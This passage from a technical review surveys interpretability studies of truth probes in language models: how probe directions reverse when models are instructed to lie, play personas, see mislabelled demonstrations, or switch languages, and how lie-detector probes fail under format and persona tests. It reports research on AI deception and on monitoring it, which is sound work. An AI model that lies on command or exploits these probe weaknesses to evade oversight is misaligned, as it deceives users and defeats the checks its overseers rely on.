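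They trained probes at the last token before the verdict to predict whether the statement was true. They probed the outputs of single attention heads, whereas the other studies here probed the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head's output has 128 numbers.

Before about layer 23 of 80, many of the probes trained under the honest prompt also worked under the lying prompt, some with around 90% accuracy, and the weights of the two sets of probes had very high cosine similarity. After that layer, transfer accuracy fell as low as 10% for many heads, and the two sets of probe directions became nearly opposite.

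Campbell and colleagues also stored the head outputs from an honest run and inserted them into a lying run on the same statement. Replacing all the heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 tokens, raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then searched for the heads that mattered and found 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads. Replacing only those raised accuracy on scientific facts to 83%. Inserting outputs from a lying run into an honest run lowered accuracy from 96% to 20%.

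They had chosen the 46 heads using only 50 statements and one pair of prompts, and the effect varied across prompts and topics. With a different lying prompt and a different opening to the reply, the repaired model matched the honest one on several topics. With the original prompts, accuracy on statements about inventors rose only from 20% to 40%, compared with 81% for the honest model.

Accuracy on scientific facts also depended on how many tokens the replacement covered. Replacing the 46 heads' outputs at the last token alone brought accuracy to only 9%, at the last five tokens to 35%, and at the last 15 to 70%. The probes read only the last token, so they captured the result of a process that takes place largely at earlier tokens.

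### Outputs and probes under deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared three instructions, which told a model to assess a statement as an honest assistant, as an assistant with no description, or as a dishonest assistant that must assess it incorrectly. They tested the answers of seven instruction-tuned models and probed two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, at the last token before the answer.

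The table below shows, in percent, how often the model's written answer matches the truth and how often a probe predicts the prescribed answer. The probe is TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues built on t_G and Long and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements. In the paper by Long and colleagues, the caption of the table reporting the first quantity also mentions a probe, but the low numbers under the deceptive instruction only make sense for the model's answers.

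| Model | Quantity | Neutral | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | answer matches truth, affirmative | 97 | 97 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | answer matches truth, negated | 94 | 93 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | probe predicts prescribed answer, layer 16 | 86 | 83 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | answer matches truth, affirmative | 98 | 98 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | answer matches truth, negated | 96 | 95 | 44 |
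| Gemma-2-9B | probe predicts prescribed answer, layer 21 | 85 | 83 | 84 |

Long and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that all their models readily follow the deceptive instruction. When told to answer wrongly, Mistral-7B was still right on 92% of affirmative statements, Qwen2.5-7B on 79%, Llama-3.1-70B on 60% and Gemma-2-2B on 49%. A figure near 50% could mean that a model lied about half the statements or that it gave the same answer to all of them. Only the two models that the researchers went on to probe reversed most of their answers, and both did so less reliably when the statement contained "not".

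Probes can predict the prescribed answer under every instruction. This doesn't show whether the truth direction reverses, because Long and colleagues trained a new probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so swapping the labels would turn a probe for the prescribed answer into an equally accurate probe for truth, with its direction reversed.

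Long and colleagues argue that the model preserves its knowledge of the facts because one boundary in the middle layers predicts the answer called for by each of the three instructions. But such a boundary would track the answer, so under the deceptive instruction it would classify true statements as false and false ones as true. Training a probe under one instruction and applying it unchanged to the other two would have settled the matter, and they had already collected the activations needed.

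### Sparse features and the average that cancels

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, ideally with one recognisable meaning per feature. The list had about 128,000 features for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma. The Llama autoencoder was trained on the base model's activations, although the experiment used the instruction-tuned version.

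For each instruction, they averaged every feature over the whole dataset and compared the averages. The neutral and honest instructions gave similar averages at all layers of Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. For the honest and deceptive instructions, the cosine similarity and the share of common features dropped sharply between layers 10 and 16. At layer 16, they found a feature that was active almost only under the honest instruction.

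They interpret this as a reorientation of the model's truth axis. However, each average combines true and false statements. In the two-dimensional model, averaging over equal numbers of both removes everything that depends on the truth label τ and leaves μ, the general position of the activations. Sparse features are not a linear function of the activation, so this holds only approximately for them, but the comparison still mainly measures how the prompts differ. A feature that is on for "honest" and off for "dishonest" could be a useful detector of deceptive instructions, but it may not indicate whether a statement is true.

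A better measure would subtract the average for false statements from the average for true ones under each instruction, then compare these differences across instructions. It would also help to include an instruction that is as unusual as the deceptive one but leaves the right answers unchanged, because otherwise it is hard to tell an effect of lying from an effect of any strongly worded prompt.

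### Conversations in which the model plays a part

A user can also change a model's answers by drawing it into a role, without asking for falsehoods. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-no questions, supplied both possible answers to each, and recorded the model's activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

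They summarised the results as a margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all the questions. A positive margin means that the probe scores the factual answers higher overall, and a negative margin means that the scores have reversed.

In a warm-up experiment, the model was told that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything with the opposite. The separation between true and false answers weakened after this instruction and reversed after a couple of examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, so the effect is not limited to truth.

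Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was factual. They therefore refitted it on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, which should yield a direction that works in both cases. This resembles adding negated sentences to a truth probe's training data.

The new probe was then tested on two role-play conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's margin stayed positive on generic questions throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. The model's own accuracy followed the same pattern:

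| Questions | Without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is better evidence than the questions about a model's consciousness, because the factual answers to those are debatable. In the chakras conversation, the reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, the first layers where factuality could be read, and persisted through the later layers.

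Two further experiments indicate that the role, and not simply the amount of text, causes the change. In one, two copies of a model argued about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. The probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed, although the text only got longer. In the other, the model wrote a science-fiction story about either a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious. The scores hardly changed after the sun story and changed somewhat after the language model story, though much less than after the role-play conversations.

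The reversals occur even when the model did not write the conversation itself. Lampinen and colleagues mostly replayed scripts from other sources, and a conversation that Gemma had actually held gave similar results. When they extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin moved back towards the facts but stayed below zero. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it follows context less well.

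### Personas that leave the probe unmoved

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found nearly the opposite in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures and scored false statements that the figure would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether exists. For comparison, they scored false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

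With a persona in the system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character in every test. But the probe still scored the character's false beliefs close to other false statements, with only a small shift towards the character's view. Even after Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, the scores for those beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The fine-tuned model defended the character's false claims only 14% of the time when a user challenged them.

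The contrast between the studies may come from how the role was set up. A description of Darwin in a system prompt may affect a model differently from several exchanges in which the model has already made the claims in question. The place of measurement seems a less likely explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a statement in the user's message, where the model has no answer to prepare, while Lampinen and colleagues read the answer itself, but Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same result when the statement is in the model's own reply. The role explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and probes.

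### Personas, formats and compliance

A third study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), ties the effect of a role more closely to the effect of an instruction. The researchers gave three models one-line personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They used 15 personas with about 100 questions each, and the dataset contains 8,916 answers that the models wrote themselves, either as the persona or as an ordinary assistant.

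If every true answer comes from the assistant and every false one from a persona, a probe can succeed by detecting the system prompt. So von Klinski and colleagues also paired the persona's prompt with both answers. For example, a flat-earther's prompt could precede either the persona's own answer or the assistant's correct one.

They added a test that involves neither lying nor a role. A user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. One reply, "(13)", is correct but in round brackets, and the other, "[11]", is wrong but in the requested format. The table gives the AUROC for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for four earlier probes and one that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

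| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona's prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Factual statements after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
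| True and false statements, plus prescribed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the four earlier probes in the table fell below chance when both answers shared a prompt. All four nearly always ranked the wrong answer in the right format above the correct answer. The one earlier probe that passed this test, which the table omits, was reversed on the personas, with an AUROC of 0.196.

The probe in the first row is the most informative. Its training data included negated sentences, so it should work for both polarities, but it reverses when a reply breaks a formatting rule. A component that generalizes across polarity therefore may not generalize across instructions.

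The last probe was trained on the same statements plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The training data included both the right and wrong answers to these questions, labeled by truth. The wrong answer was compliant and by far the more probable, so the probe could not succeed by following compliance or probability. Its success on the format test is unsurprising because its training data separated truth from compliance. Its AUROC of at least 0.900 on personas in all three models is more impressive because personas did not appear in training.

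Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They put "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements, so that the false statement is the expected one. Probes trained on any one of five ordinary kinds of truth transferred to the other four but did poorly on these statements. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

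### The instruction as a sign

The equation for negation needs only a change of variable to cover these cases. Let s be +1 when the prompt asks for the true answer and −1 when it asks for the opposite. For a statement with truth label τ,

a ≈ μ_s + τ t_G + τs u

Here μ_s is the average activation under the instruction, t_G is the component that is the same under both instructions, and u is the component that changes sign between them. The product τs is +1 when the prescribed answer is "True" and −1 when it is "False", so u encodes the prescribed answer. Jayabahu draws the same parallel, with the role in place of polarity and the prescribed answer in place of t_P. Under honest instructions, τ and τs are always equal, so a probe trained only on activations from honest instructions cannot separate them.

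The truth vector is t_G + u under the honest instruction and t_G − u under the lying one. Campbell and colleagues found that the cosine between these two directions is near 1 in the early layers, so u is short compared with t_G there. In the later layers the cosine is close to −1, so u is much longer than t_G. If t_G and u are perpendicular, a cosine of −0.9 means u is about 4.4 times as long as t_G. These lengths are only rough because the measured cosines are between logistic regression weights.

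Under an instruction to lie, probes transfer in early layers and reverse in later ones, whereas under negation they reverse early and recover later. In both cases, the later layers represent what the model needs for its reply, which is the truth of the whole sentence when it judges a negated sentence honestly and the opposite of the truth when it lies.

A bare statement prescribes no answer, so s = 0 is a natural choice for it. Its truth vector is then t_G, halfway between the honest and lying vectors. If t_G and u are perpendicular and the bare vector has a cosine of c with the honest one, the cosine between the honest and lying vectors must be 2c² − 1. Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular probes, which would correspond to c of about 0.1 and a cosine of −0.98 between the honest and lying vectors. Campbell and colleagues saw a similar, almost complete reversal in their later layers.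 But Poulis and colleagues measured different tokens in their two prompts and did not ask the model to lie, and Campbell and colleagues did not test bare statements. A proper test would need difference-of-means vectors for the bare, honest and lying cases, measured at the same token of the same model.

Role-play fits this equation less well. The same conversation reversed questions about chakras but left generic ones unchanged, so s can't depend on the prompt alone. It would have to be +1 for some questions and −1 for others, depending on what the role implies. A more serious problem is that Lampinen and colleagues had already trained their probe on both values of s by including opposite day. If one component u explained every reversal, this training should have removed its influence, and the probe should have kept working on chakras. But the probe reversed on those questions, so a role must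 change something that opposite day doesn't.

Yet von Klinski and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding prescribed wrong answers to the training data, and their probe transferred to personas. Both studies included Gemma 3 27B, but one probe read the answer word and the other read a marker at the end of the reply. A one-line persona is also a milder intervention than a long exchange in character. The general form v_c = t_G + u_c, with a separate remainder for each context, can fit both results. The version with a single component that changes sign fits lying on command, and perhaps brief personas, but not every role.

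### A reversed estimate or a planned answer

Campbell and colleagues suggest that when the model lies, it first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses this estimate around layers 19 to 23. Another possible explanation is that the estimate stays the same and the later layers represent the answer the model is about to give. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed representation encodes truth, the intention to lie or the answer token.

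The equation doesn't distinguish between these accounts, because it only describes the average activations. To tell them apart, we need to know whether t_G, the component that stays fixed, survives in the later layers. If the model had reversed its estimate of truth, truth would be readable there only with the opposite sign. If it had only added a plan for its answer, a probe trained on both instructions should still detect the truth.

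Head outputs are weak evidence about whether a model told to lie has lost its earlier estimate of the truth. A head's output is only part of what one layer adds to the residual stream, so the earlier estimate may still be in the stream even if later heads lack an unreversed truth signal. Inserting the honest run's activations into the lying run doesn't settle the question either, because the truth and the planned answer coincide in an honest run and the intervention could have restored either one.

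Campbell and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's attention contributes directly to the model's preference for the correct verdict over the wrong one. Layers before 40 contribute almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 account for most of the preference. The representation reverses some 20 layers before that. If the later layers encode a planned answer, the plan forms long before the model starts to favour the word itself.

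The results of von Klinski and colleagues support the second account. In most cases, their probe reads truth from the residual stream somewhere in the middle layers, even when the prompt prescribes the wrong answer, so at least in those layers the model has not replaced the truth with its opposite. The format test also shows that a probe can reverse when the prompt changes only the form of the reply and requires nothing false. That reversal is hard to explain as a change in the model's estimate of whether 7 + 6 is 13.

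Role-play is the harder case because a model playing a believer in chakras might treat their power as a fact. Lampinen and colleagues favour a description in terms of roles over one in terms of beliefs, because the scores flip quickly in the argument between two models. The persona study by Sturgeon and colleagues also supports the description in terms of roles. But Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model by adding a direction that made it answer "Yes" more often to questions without a conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same direction made "No" more likely, but it had no such opposite effect after the conversation about consciousness. In some roles, then, the conversation also changes how the model turns its activations into answers, which we would not expect if the probe merely read a plan.

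## False demonstrations in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, the user writes several solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question, and the model continues the pattern. If the demonstrations contain a consistent error, the model tends to copy it. The prescribed answer is then wrong, even though the prompt contains no instruction to answer wrongly.

### Copying a consistent error

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied this with prompts like the one below, which is based on one of their simplest tasks. It begins with an instruction to classify each object as a plant/vegetable, a sport or an animal.

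| Line of the prompt | Correct labels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| onions: | plant/vegetable | sport |
| hockey: | sport | animal |
| horse: | animal | plant/vegetable |
| garlic: | plant/vegetable | sport |
| kale: | (model answers) | (model answers) |

Kale is a vegetable in both versions, but its permuted label is "sport". Each class keeps the same wrong label throughout the prompt, so the model can learn the error as a rule.

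Halawi and colleagues applied this scheme to 14 datasets on sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, inference and topics. They tested eight base models from 2019 to 2023, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and prompts with half the labels correct lowered it by 12.

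A model given false demonstrations could lose accuracy because it copies the wrong labels or because the labels confuse it. Tasks with more than two labels can distinguish these cases, since a confused model would spread its mistakes over all the wrong labels. GPT-J chose the wrong label prescribed by the demonstrations more often as their number grew, and with 40 demonstrations it did so at twice the initial rate.

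### Decoding an answer from every layer

To find out where in the model the error arises, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that turns the activation at any layer into a prediction. A model normally makes its prediction by normalising the activation from the last layer and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The logit lens does the same with the activation h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

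logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The result is the answer the model would give if it skipped the later layers. Halawi and colleagues corrected it for any constant preference for one label. With two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was higher than its median over the dataset.

In early layers, accuracy rose similarly with correct and permuted labels. The two curves separated at a depth called the critical layer, after which accuracy kept improving with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. The separation came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. The pattern also varied with the wording of the prompt. Of 15 formats for the same film reviews, ten showed accuracy with permuted labels rising and then falling, four did not, and one worked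 poorly even with correct labels.

If late layers introduce the error, removing them should improve accuracy. Halawi and colleagues tested this by setting the output of the late layers to zero and, separately, by removing only the attention heads in those layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted, late layers removed | Permuted, late heads removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct, late layers removed |
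|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J shows a large gain. Its gap between correct and permuted labels shrank from 28 points to 16, so the false demonstrations had already somewhat affected the remaining layers. The gains in the other two models are small enough to be noise, although Halawi and colleagues report that stopping early helped on most datasets in every model. In Llama-2-7B, stopping after layer 19 helped on all 14 datasets.

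They call this effect overthinking. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) tests early exiting as a safeguard, letting a model stop at an intermediate layer when it meets a threshold. On most of the paper's datasets, the early answers were more accurate than the full model's when the context was harmful. Some thresholds improved accuracy in this way without a significant loss when the context was helpful.

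### The heads that copy false labels

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They call these false induction heads.

They scored each head by how much attention it put, from the end of the prompt, on the labels of examples in the same class as the question. They then subtracted its total attention to all other labels, divided by the number of other classes. For example, if there are three classes and the question is "kale", a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. High scores appeared mostly around and after the critical layers.

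Halawi and colleagues then set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the five heads using only the toy task, but removing them also helped on real datasets. On the toy task, the heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while random sets of heads averaged about zero.

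More than half of the gap remained, so these heads account for only part of it. Halawi and colleagues add that zeroing a head's output can push later activations outside their normal range and so lower accuracy for an unrelated reason.

### Why a decoded answer is not a truth score

These experiments measure the answer the model is preparing, which could change while the truth direction stays fixed. For "kale:", the logit lens compares the scores of "plant/vegetable" and "sport". Apart from the normalisation, the difference between two token scores is the inner product of the activation with a fixed direction, the row of W_U for one token minus the row for the other. That direction depends on the label words and was not fitted to separate true statements from false ones. At the colon, the prompt does not yet contain a complete claim about kale that could be true or false.

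Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is a stricter test than a probe because it counts only information along a direction that the model uses to produce its output. A probe could find any right answer that the lens finds, and may also succeed where the lens fails. So when decoded accuracy drops in late layers, the right answer may still be readable along another direction, such as t_G.

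### Truth probes after false examples

No published study seems to have applied a frozen truth probe, layer by layer, to prompts with consistently mislabelled demonstrations. In the closest test, Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and applied them to multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The results were nearly identical whether all five demonstrations were correct or the last three were wrong.

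This result may not mean that false examples leave the truth direction unchanged, because Bao and colleagues probed layer 12 of 32, possibly before the examples took effect. In Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers, permuted labels start to matter only at layers 13 to 17. Bao and colleagues themselves connect their result to the insensitivity of early layers. Their wrong examples also contained no rule to copy, because a wrong option in one exam question does not determine which option would be wrong in the next.

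Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day prompt, which reversed a truth probe, followed its instruction with two wrong answers, one of which claimed that the Earth is larger than the Sun. With the full prompt, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on generic factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe also reversed in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise. The probe reversed only after the wrong answers, which suggests that examples have an effect of their own. But the instruction always came first, so the experiment can't show what the examples would do alone.

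Errors in a model's earlier work can have a similar effect. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether a step in a multi-step task, such as one that involves calling software tools, was correct. They trained the probes only on cases where all previous steps were correct. They then tested them on identical steps that followed either correct or faulty work, and the AUROC was substantially lower after faulty work.

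In a harder test, every prompt contained an earlier error. The wrong next steps continued the error, and the right ones contradicted it. All the probes on activations scored at or below chance, so they tended to give higher scores to steps that fitted the faulty history. A probe on attention patterns, which are the weights the model gives to different parts of the text, scored well above chance. The activation probes seem to have learned whether a step is consistent with the earlier steps, which matches correctness only when those steps are right. A few-shot prompt with wrong labels creates the same conflict between consistency and correctness, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

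### An overwritten answer or a redefined task

A model's wrong answer after wrong demonstrations has two main explanations. In the overwriting account, early layers compute the right label and late layers replace it with one copied from the demonstrations. In the redefinition account, the demonstrations change which answer counts as correct. A person shown the permuted prompt might reasonably conclude that "sport" is a code word for vegetables and answer "sport" for kale, while still knowing that kale is a vegetable.

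Halawi and colleagues tested a version of the redefinition account by replacing the film review labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". They reasoned that if the model merely learned new names for the classes, the decoded answers should look the same with both kinds of label. But in early layers, accuracy was above chance only with the meaningful labels.

However, redefinition in late layers would also produce this result. Only the demonstrations connect "A" with a good review, so early layers have no ordinary meaning to use. With the letters, the "wrong" labels are only a different naming convention, yet accuracy still declined in the late layers. The test shows that early layers use the usual meanings of words, but late layers may still be learning the new convention.

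Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that models compute the right answer and then overwrite it. Liu gave six base models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12% in every model, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 but never by layer 14. According to Liu, a model that was inferring the task from the examples would not discard the right answer.

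Liu's results are limited evidence for a correct answer in the middle layers, because Liu measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs. Layers that favoured "dog" for every input would also score 100%. Balanced labels don't rule out this bias, because it would appear with them too. Accuracy also fell to 49% in the late layers with balanced labels, so the false demonstrations explain only part of the drop.

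Redefinition could also produce this order of events. A model that has learned to call vegetables "sport" must still identify kale as a vegetable before it can apply the rule, so the ordinary answer could appear first and the prescribed one later. Liu's prompts are somewhat better evidence for overwriting, since a model can answer "cat" every time without identifying the input.

Copying better explains some of Liu's other results. Placing one correct demonstration last raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while placing it first had no effect. A model that weighed all eight examples to infer a task should not depend so heavily on their order. When the labels were five different nonsense words, models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The demonstrations seem to have determined which answers were allowed, which could count as redefining the task in a limited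 sense.

Liu also replaced the attention outputs in three layers of Pythia-1B with those from a balanced prompt, which closed 98% of the gap in the probability of the right answer. But setting the most influential heads to zero did not reduce the effect, unlike in Halawi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J. Liu suggests that other heads compensate.

Studies of the models' final answers disagree on whether examples can redefine labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters demonstrations with inverted labels, and the models never answered correctly under the inverted meaning. Following the examples more closely only made them less accurate. Yet *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels on tasks that require understanding a text, for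 instance when "hate" became "non-hate", and that more examples generally helped. The tasks, models and measures differ, so the two results may not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to defend a general claim that examples can or cannot redefine labels.

False examples may also make the model treat the whole text as unreliable. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events in the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that has learned this pattern should rely less on its stored knowledge after a false statement. In their toy model, a false statement made the next prediction less confident. The true answer for the earlier subject then scored as high as the right answer for the new one, but the false answer given in the earlier statement did not. This could explain some loss of accuracy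 after random labels, but not why GPT-J increasingly chose the specific label that the permutation prescribed.

Two experiments could separate copying from redefinition more directly:

- Researchers could complete the permuted prompt with "kale: sport" or "kale: plant/vegetable" and apply a frozen truth probe to the end of the label at every layer. If the model only copies labels, "kale: sport" should still score as false. If the examples have redefined the labels, it should score as true, while the plain sentence "Kale is a vegetable." keeps its usual score. The probe's training data would have to include prescribed wrong answers, as in the work of von Klinski and colleagues, because a probe that follows the prescribed answer would reverse on either account.
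- They could leave one class out of the demonstrations. If vegetables are labelled "sport" and sports are labelled "animal", a model that has worked out the permutation can infer that a horse should be labelled "plant/vegetable". A head that copies labels from earlier animals would have nothing to copy. Only a positive result would be informative, because a model might redefine the labels it has seen without inferring the missing one.

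## Language-general and language-specific parts of a concept direction

Translating a sentence changes most of its tokens but not its truth. It also doesn't change which answer the prompt calls for, whereas an instruction to lie or a set of mislabelled examples does. A truth probe trained on English sentences should therefore also work on German ones. If it doesn't, either the activations differ between the two languages in a way that affects the probe, or the model hasn't learned the facts in German.

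### An offset or a different truth vector

In language l, the activation of a statement with truth label τ is roughly

a ≈ μ_l + τ v_l

Here μ_l is the average activation in language l, and v_l = t_G + u_l is that language's truth vector. Both can vary by language. The difference between μ_l and the English average is the language offset, which moves true and false statements by the same amount.

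Suppose we fit a probe's direction w and threshold in English. In another language l, the offset shifts every score by w · (μ_l − μ_English). This shift can put the threshold in the wrong place, but it doesn't change how true and false statements rank. Their ranking depends on w · v_l and reverses if this product is negative.

In the invented example below, the English truth vector is (2, 1), the probe points along it, and the threshold is 0. For simplicity, all true statements in a language share one activation, and all false statements share another.

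| Language | Average activation | Truth vector | Score, true | Score, false | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | −5 | 100% | 1 |
| A | (6, 0) | (2, 1) | 17 | 7 | 50% | 1 |
| B | (−2, 4) | (2, 1) | 5 | −5 | 100% | 1 |
| C | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Language A differs from English only by an offset, which makes the truth probe label every statement true, though it still ranks the statements correctly. Language B also has a large offset, but it is perpendicular to the probe and so doesn't change the probe's scores. A classifier could still tell B from English perfectly, so a model can represent language very clearly without disturbing a truth probe. Language C has no offset, but its truth vector points in a different direction, which reverses the ranking.

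Researchers can use the AUROC to distinguish these cases only if they compute it within each language. If they pool English and A, the false statements in A (7) score higher than the true ones in English (5), and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The drop makes the truth vector look partly language-specific, although it is identical in the two languages.

### Subtracting the mean or projecting out a subspace

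The simplest way to correct an offset is to subtract each language's average activation from the activations for that language. In the example, this restores the scores of 5 and −5 in language A but does not help with language C. The method doesn't require truth labels in the new language, but it does require knowing which language each text is in.

Subtracting each language's average also requires a balanced sample. If a share q of the sample is true, the average is μ_l + (2q − 1)v_l, so subtracting it also removes some of the truth vector unless q = 1/2. With 80% true statements, the scores in language A become 2 and −8. True statements still score higher than false ones, but they now lie much closer to the threshold. The topics should also match across languages, because if one sample is football reports and the other is chemistry, the averages differ by topic as well as by language.

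Another approach removes a whole language subspace:

1. Compute the average activation in each of k languages, ideally on translations of the same texts.
2. Subtract the overall average from each of them. The results span at most k − 1 dimensions.
3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace and write them as the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Replace every activation h with h − QQᵀh, which has no component in the subspace.

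The same projection applies to every text, so nobody has to identify the text's language, but it also removes any truth information in the subspace. For English and A, the subspace is the first axis. Projecting it out shortens their truth vectors from (2, 1) to (0, 1), so true and false statements lie less than half as far apart. Language C's truth vector also becomes (0, 1), which corrects its reversal, but only because its difference from English happened to lie along the same axis as A's offset. If step 1 includes B, the subspace fills the whole plane, and projecting it out removes everything.

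If the language directions come from classifiers trained to recognise each language, projecting them out may leave part of the offset behind. As with truth, a classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between two averages.

Offsets of some kind exist throughout current models. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear classifiers at all 268 layers across six models to recognise English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German from the activation at the last token of a sentence. Before the first layer, accuracy averaged 18 to 20% per model, where chance is 20%. After the first layer, it was 93% or higher. The last token is usually punctuation, which probably reveals little about the language until the first layer brings in information from earlier tokens.

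Kim and Lee report an average accuracy of 99.8%, but their results for individual models average between 85.5% and 96.2%. By either figure, the model's language is easy to decode at almost any layer. The offset's effect on a truth probe depends on how much of the offset lies along the probe's direction, which they did not measure.

### Truth in German

Bürger and colleagues tested whether truth has the same direction in German as in English. They machine-translated the first 50 statements of each of their six topics into German, along with the negated versions, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked all 600. Their classifier TTPD, which is based on t_G and was trained only on English, was a few percentage points less accurate on the German statements than on English ones.

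Both the direction and the threshold came from English, so an offset along the probe or a different truth vector could have lowered this accuracy. The small drop therefore limits how large either could be. Suppose, for example, that accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, the activations are normally distributed, and the threshold stayed in the right place. True and false statements in the other language would then be about 82% as far apart along the English direction as those in English. If the two truth vectors are equally long, their cosine is 0.82, and the part that differs is about a third as long as the part they share.

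This limits Kretschmar's suggestion that t_G might contain a part that changes sign in another language. Such a part could exist in German, but it would have to be much shorter than the stable part.

When Bürger and colleagues added the German statements, no third principal component appeared, but this is weaker evidence against a language-specific truth vector than it seems. Subtracting each dataset's average had already removed any language offset, and such a vector could have appeared as a component only if it was long. If half the difference between the English and German vectors were half as long as t_G, the variance along this difference would be a quarter of the variance along t_G. At this layer t_G explains about a third of the truth-related variance, so the new component would explain less than a tenth and could easily be missed.

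The German test is also easy because German is closely related to English and well represented in training data. Many of the statements also depend on names that are the same in both languages, as in "Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland", which falsely places Ajmer in Russia. The sample is small too, with only 50 statements. At 90% accuracy, this gives a standard error of about four points for a single dataset, which is as large as the drop. A stronger test would use a language more distant from English, with a different script, and report AUROC and accuracy separately.

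### Swapping concepts between translation prompts

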